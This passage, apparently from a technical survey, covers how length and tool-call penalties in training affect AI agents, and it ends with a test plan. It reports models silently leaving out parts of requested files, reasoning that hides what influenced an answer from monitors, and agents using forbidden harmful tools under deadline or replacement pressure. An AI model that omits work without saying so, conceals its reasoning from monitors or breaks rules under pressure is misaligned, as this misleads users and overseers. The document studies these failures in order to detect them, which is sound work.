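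On GAIA, a set of 165 questions that need many tool calls, the low-effort setting cut the 27-billion-parameter model's calls from 10.7 to 5.2 and raised its success rate from 51.3% to 57.4%. It cut a 9-billion-parameter model's calls from 8.3 to 3.4 and barely changed its success rate. But the 9-billion-parameter model lost accuracy on all four sets of simpler questions, where there was less to cut, and on one set it dropped from 75.8% to 63.2%.

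Ye and colleagues also had a model classify the calls that training removed from the 9-billion-parameter agent's GAIA runs. It judged that 58% were repeats, 20% added no new information, and 21% were necessary. The penalty for missing evidence seems to have made little difference on this test, since a version without it had almost the same success rate (39.6% against 39.8%).

Penalizing tool calls does not necessarily lower accuracy. When *ToolSciVer* (2026) penalized tool calls by a model that checks scientific claims against figures, calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74 per claim and accuracy rose by 4 to 5 points on two tests. Tool use can also collapse without such a penalty. *ParaVT* (2026) trained a video model with no penalty on tool calls, and its calls fell from 2.5 per run to none within seven training steps. Penalizing the model for skipping the tools kept it using them. If calls disappear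 during training with a penalty, repeating the run without it can help show whether the penalty was the cause.

The point in training at which a time penalty is added may matter as much as its formula. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training can teach an agent to avoid tools before it learns when they help. When Cognition trained SWE-check for accuracy and speed together from the start, the model was fast but shallow, so the company trained for accuracy first and added the latency penalty afterwards. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports that the finished model matched Claude Opus 4.6 on the company's own tests of the kind it had trained on, but remained well behind on unfamiliar ones.

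### Keeping tests, file reading and questions

The unit of the charge determines which useful work an agent is most likely to skip. A charge per turn discourages running the tests after every edit. A charge per call discourages opening many files, and a charge on tool output discourages reading long files or printing a full test log. A charge on clock time heavily penalizes running a ten-minute test suite, even though it takes only one call and a few tokens.

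A discount that looks mild can be strong when it applies to every turn. Raising the chance of success from 90% to 99%, for example by testing code, is worth up to 9 extra steps at γ = 0.99 but only one extra turn at γ = 0.95. Running the tests takes one turn and fixing what they reveal takes at least another, so training would favour submitting the code untested.

Several protections are available:

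- **A free allowance.** *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) charges only for calls beyond one and a half times the number in a reference solution, so a task that needs four calls allows six. It counts calls and not steps, so that an agent which correctly makes three calls in parallel doesn't appear to have made two too many.
- **Credit for the work itself.** *The Verification Horizon* (2026) includes a scoring guide for coding agents that marks down redundant commands but also marks down missing verification. An agent that runs its scripts and checks the results scores 4 out of 4 on that item, and one that leaves all the checking to the user scores 0.
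- **Feedback on the particular mistake.** Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* points out that one bad call among hundreds barely changes the final reward. Cursor inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's token probabilities. It then trains the model to reproduce those probabilities without the hint, on that turn only. This can discourage one kind of wasted call without making every call more expensive.

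Waste is hard to identify automatically. HERO's per-turn penalty, for example, applies to the 20% of turns in which the model was most certain of what to write, because repeated calls and faulty commands are more common there. But a model also has little uncertainty when it runs a familiar test command, so the penalty could fall on routine checks too.

When an agent asks the user a question, the reply can take an hour, so a clock-time charge should stop while the agent waits, as it should for any other pause. The question still uses a turn. The scoring guide in *The Verification Horizon* lowers the mark of an agent that often stops to ask about things it could do itself, which is reasonable, but the same item gives no credit for necessary questions. To make necessary questions worthwhile, the training tasks have to include some ambiguous requests, a simulated user who can clarify them, and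 a verifier that fails the agent for guessing wrong.

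## Testing a trained model for shortcuts

A length penalty can leave accuracy intact on the training problems and still change how a model works on other tasks. Competition mathematics requires little of the tedious work involved in proofreading a document or copying out unchanged code. A model trained on it can therefore learn that short responses get more reward, without encountering cases where hurrying causes a mistake. To find out whether the penalty changed more than length, a designer has to test the model on tasks that take time to do carefully.

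### A matching control run

The test compares two models trained from the same checkpoint, on the same prompts and for the same number of steps, one with the penalty and one without. The model without the penalty is needed because further training changes a model even when there is no penalty.

Arora and Zanette's results show why this matters. They trained two DeepSeek-R1 models on mathematics, then also tested them on logic puzzles and on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge:

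| Model and test | Before training | Trained without a penalty | Trained with α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, logic puzzles | 82.6% | 82.2% | 77.7% |
| 7B, everyday knowledge | 67.0% | 66.2% | 65.3% |
| 1.5B, logic puzzles | 45.0% | 39.0% | 24.1% |
| 1.5B, everyday knowledge | 47.7% | 46.7% | 44.5% |

On the logic puzzles, the smaller model lost 21 points with the penalty, but it also lost 6 points without one. The penalty's share of the loss is only a rough estimate, because the runs without a penalty varied by about 9 points. Almost all of the 7B model's loss occurred only with the penalty. A designer who had tested only everyday knowledge would have concluded that the strongest penalty did almost no harm.

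### Proofreading and copying code

The most direct search for shortcuts is an early 2026 study that two researchers posted on an online forum. They trained Qwen3-4B and the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-Nano on about 2,400 mathematics problems, mostly for 100 steps. They used the Arora–Zanette penalty, which applies only to the length of correct answers. At its strongest, the training cut Qwen3-4B's output to about 15% of its original length.

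Accuracy on AIME 2025 appeared to hold steady, but the researchers sampled only one response per problem at each checkpoint. With 30 problems, each score has a standard error of about 9 points, so the check rules out a collapse in accuracy but not a moderate loss.

In the first shortcut test, Qwen3-4B had to count the spelling errors in a 2,500-token text that contained one, "independant". Before training, the model recited the text word by word and answered correctly in 94 of 100 attempts. After 100 training steps with α = 0.4, it answered correctly in 84. In about half of the 16 failures, it had considered the text a paragraph at a time and reported no errors, which accounts for about eight of the ten additional mistakes.

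The model chose this method at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty seems to have affected its plan and not just its wording. When the researchers told it to work step by step, it went back to checking every word. The model could still use the careful method, but did so less often by default.

The drop is about 2.3 standard errors, which would be unusual by chance but is not conclusive. It also comes from one text with one misspelling. The researchers compared the penalized model with the model before training, without a result for the unpenalized run, so some of the change could come from the 100 steps of mathematics training rather than the penalty.

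The second test did include that control. In each task, the model received a code file containing a class, which is a group of related functions called methods. It had to turn one method into a standalone function, update everything that used it, and return the complete file. The researchers sampled 50 responses per task from three versions of Qwen3-4B: the original, one trained for 100 steps without a penalty, and one trained for 100 steps at α = 0.4 and another 60 at α = 0.6.

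The penalized model's success rate fell sharply on two of the tasks. The model wrote the new function correctly and began copying out the class, but often stopped where the old method had been and left out everything after it. None of the omitted methods needed changes. When the researchers reordered the class so that a later method needed an edit, the model's performance recovered fully.

They describe this as a mild form of laziness, because the model made every important change and skipped only text that already existed. This is fair, but the user asked for a complete file, and anyone who replaced the old file with the new one would lose working code. A second language model, asked to look for signs of the omission in the first model's reasoning, found none. A designer therefore has to inspect the finished work, preferably with a program that checks whether every required part is present.

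### Refusals and ordinary conversation

The same researchers gave three models 2,500 requests involving fraud or deception. A judge model sorted the responses into full compliance, compliance with caveats, refusal with an explanation, and terse refusal. All three penalized models gave more terse refusals than versions trained without a penalty, by roughly 5 percentage points in Qwen3-4B, 8 in the 7B DeepSeek-R1 model and 3 in Nemotron-Nano. Explained refusals became less common. The share of requests the models complied with changed only slightly, and in different directions.

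Leaving out the explanation makes a refusal shorter, so this looks like another way the models reduce length. It doesn't make them more willing to help with fraud, but it matters for a product that should explain why it declined or suggest a legitimate alternative. The mathematics training contained no such requests, so the tendency to be brief had spread well beyond the problems the models were trained on.

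They found no clear change in ordinary conversation. They took 100 single-message requests from WildBench, a collection of real user conversations, and had a judge compare answers from Qwen3-4B trained with and without the penalty. The two versions looked very similar in confident falsehoods, confused reasoning, hostile tone, and giving too much or too little information. A sample of 100 would reveal a large change but could easily miss a rise in some fault from 5% to 10% of answers.

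### Whether shorter reasoning hides influences

People and monitoring programs read a model's reasoning to find out why it gave an answer. Researchers call the reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, lists length penalties among the reasons to expect such monitoring to become less useful, because these penalties reward a model for compressing what it writes.

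A common test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A. If the model chooses another answer without the hint and A with it, the hint presumably changed the answer, and the reasoning should reveal that. Arora and Zanette reported that their length penalty made such reasoning less faithful, while the forum study reported that the reasoning became more faithful.

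Much of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor". In the forum study, a judge model counted the reasoning as faithful only if it used the hint as grounds for the answer. Suppose a model mentions the professor's view, writes that it should decide for itself, and then arrives at A. Its reasoning would pass the word search but not the judge model's test.

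Suppose that, before training, 60 out of 100 answers that a hint changed mention the hint, and 20 give it as a reason. If training with a penalty changes these figures to 45 and 30, the share that mention the hint falls by 15 points while the share that give it as a reason rises by 10, even though both are measured on the same responses.

The forum researchers applied their stricter score to the models that Arora and Zanette had trained and found that faithfulness rose with the penalty. When they counted mentions instead, their results were close to the earlier ones for all but one model. They had to try several positions for the hint to get this match, because the rates differed quite a lot between the start, middle and end of the prompt. They used the middle for their main tests, which covered 5,000 questions.

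The stricter score is better for learning why a model gave an answer, since a mention followed by a denial would mislead a reader. However, it covers only the answers that the hint changed and doesn't measure how many there are. If a hint changes 10% of answers and the reasoning conceals this in 60% of them, 6% of all answers have a hidden influence. If the hint changes 20% of a later model's answers and the reasoning conceals this in 40% of them, the later model has a higher faithfulness rate, but the share of all answers with a hidden influence has risen to 8%.

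The researchers also checked whether the penalized Qwen3-4B was more faithful only because training had made it produce more of the short responses that were already faithful. At equal length, it was still more faithful, and the shift towards shorter responses could account for only about 41% of the increase in faithfulness in the most heavily penalized version. In a follow-up test, the researchers asked the models directly whether the hint had been a significant influence. The penalized models acknowledged it more often, even when shown reasoning written by the original model. The researchers have not confirmed an explanation, and they caution that faithfulness could fall if training shortened the reasoning further.

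*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a later and broader study, found more mixed results. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B on competition mathematics with three kinds of length pressure: a tight token limit, the Kimi penalty, and L1-Exact, which puts a target length in the prompt. They tested L1-Exact at targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, making 15 combinations of model and method in total.

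They measured two things separately. For faithfulness, they asked other language models to predict the trained model's answer to a similar question, first without and then with its reasoning on the original one. If a is the share of correct predictions, the score is

(a with reasoning − a without)/(1 − a without).

For example, an improvement from 70% to 80% correct scores one third. The score fell in 11 of the 15 combinations, mostly because the trained models answered the same question less consistently, and explanations cannot compensate for that inconsistency.

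In one test, Olmo3-7B had to predict diabetes from patient records. Before training, it answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the others. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91% of attempts for patients with diabetic levels, about half of attempts for prediabetic levels and a quarter for normal levels. Its reasoning still gave glucose as the main factor, but the faithfulness score dropped from 76.7% to 11.8%.

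Some models did not become less faithful. The Kimi penalty shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65%, while its faithfulness score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%. But Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared the trained models with the same models before training, not with models trained without a penalty, so mathematics training itself may have caused some of the inconsistency.

The second measure was whether a monitor reading only the reasoning could tell that something in the prompt had changed the answer. The score is higher when the monitor catches real influences and avoids false alarms, and 1 is perfect. When the influence was a user's opinions, no trained model's score fell by more than 0.08, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. When it was a misleading remark added to a medical question, most models' scores fell by 0.1 or less. But at the 512-token target, the scores of all three models fell by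 more than 0.2, with Qwen3-4B dropping from 0.87 to 0.62.

Under the 512-token target, Qwen3-8B's reasoning left out the remark in 40% of the responses that gave the suggested answer, up from 6%. Qwen3-4B's reasoning often included the remark but presented it as agreement with a clinical argument, for instance by writing that colleagues "correctly identify" the condition. Such cases rose from 11% to 37%. A keyword search would count these responses as faithful.

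The loss was more closely related to how much the reasoning had shrunk relative to the starting model's than to its final length in tokens. So a designer can't assume that 1,000 tokens of reasoning are safe to monitor just because another model's reasoning was at that length.

The earlier studies that Lewis-Lim and colleagues review also have mixed results. MacDermott and colleagues found in 2025 that a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitoring, although some models evaded the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Kaufmann and colleagues found in 2026 that a length penalty did make reasoning harder to monitor in simple tasks. The results don't support a general rule in either direction, but they are a reason to test again after heavy compression, even if the model passed after milder compression.

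### Deadlines in the prompt

In the L1 results, training taught the model to follow a length target, but the prompt set the target. The same trained Qwen3-4B lost little when asked for 3,000 tokens and much more when asked for 512. A designer should therefore distinguish how the penalty changed the model in training from how a demand for speed affects it at the time of use.

A request in the prompt may also have almost no effect, so the first check is whether the model responds to it at all. Arora and Zanette asked the original 7B DeepSeek-R1 model to answer mathematics problems in fewer than 256 tokens, and it averaged 3,435. When they raised the limit to 4,096, it averaged 3,815.

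*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested how models that work as agents behave under pressure from messages. Each of 979 scenarios gives the agent a task, a safe tool and a harmful tool that the instructions forbid. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent then receives up to 12 messages of increasing pressure. In the time-pressure version, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour, and the messages come from increasingly senior people. Other versions use pressures such as financial loss or the threat of replacing the agent.

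Across models and types of pressure, the agents used the harmful tool in an average of 46.9% of scenarios by the highest pressure level. OpenAI's o3 used it in about 2% of scenarios with no pressure, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% under pressure. When asked, the models nearly always judged the harmful tool unsafe, so most failures did not come from failing to recognise the danger.

These figures overstate what a deadline alone would do. The 46.9% covers six kinds of pressure, and even the time messages combine the deadline with closer supervision and growing losses from delay. An agent also gets up to 12 turns with a safe tool that never works before the first message, and up to 156 by the end. Some agents might have switched after that many failures even without a deadline. A control that repeats the errors with neutral messages would separate the effect of pressure from the effect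 of repeated failure.

The later *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) also studies agents that cannot finish a task within the rules. It reports that they give up safety to complete the task, and that more advanced reasoning speeds this up because the models use it to justify breaking the rules. One remedy it explores is keeping the pressure messages away from the part of the system that makes the decision.

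Neither study trained models with a discount or length penalty, so neither shows that these make an agent more likely to break rules. The theoretical argument that they do is based on what the reward favours in training. To connect this argument to the studies, a designer can test the penalized and unpenalized models both with and without a deadline. Suppose the unpenalized model skips a required check in 5% of attempts without a deadline and 15% with one, and the penalized model skips it in 8% and 30%. The penalty then adds 3 percentage points without a deadline and 15 with one, so a test without deadlines would miss most of the effect.

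### A test plan

1. **Train the control.** Set the penalty to zero and change nothing else. If the budget allows, repeat both runs with another random seed.
2. **Choose tasks with tedious parts.** Include proofreading, copying and editing long files, checking every row of a table, and running tests before submitting code. Vary where the error or the necessary edit falls, so that a model which stops early or skims will sometimes fail.
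3. **Check the work with a program.** Record whether each required part is present, separately from whether the main result is right. Then read some of the failures to see which method the model used.
4. **Collect enough attempts.** Detecting a drop from 94% to 84% four times out of five takes about 150 attempts per model, and a drop to 89% takes about 480. Spread them over many documents, because repeated attempts on one text show only how the model handles that text.
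5. **Compare at equal length.** A shorter response may only show that the model stopped sooner. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) compare paired runs of the same question at matched reasoning lengths for this reason. If the penalized model does worse even at the same length, the penalty has changed more than where it stops.
6. **Test for hidden influences.** Add hints in several positions. Record how often they change the answer, how often the reasoning mentions them, and how often it gives them as a reason. Ask each question several times to measure consistency.
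7. **Repeat with a deadline in the prompt.** Use simulated tools for anything harmful, and include neutral messages of the same length as a control.

The designer should decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable. These results are reasons to weaken the penalty:

- The penalized model skips required work more often than the control, by more than the accepted margin, and an ordinary instruction to be thorough doesn't restore it. If the instruction does restore it, adding it to the standard prompt may be enough, provided that the model keeps following it under a deadline.
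- The model leaves out parts of the work without saying so in either its reasoning or its answer. This deserves a stricter margin than an omission that the user can see.
- The share of all answers with a hidden influence rises, or the model's answers to repeated questions become clearly less consistent than the control's.
- A deadline increases rule-breaking more in the penalized model than in the control.

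If both models have got worse by the same amount, weakening the penalty will not help, and the designer should look at the training problems instead. If only the penalized model fails, and only on one kind of task, the designer may be able to fix this without changing the penalty by adding such tasks to training, with a verifier that rejects incomplete work. The designer then has to repeat the tests on tasks outside the new training set.
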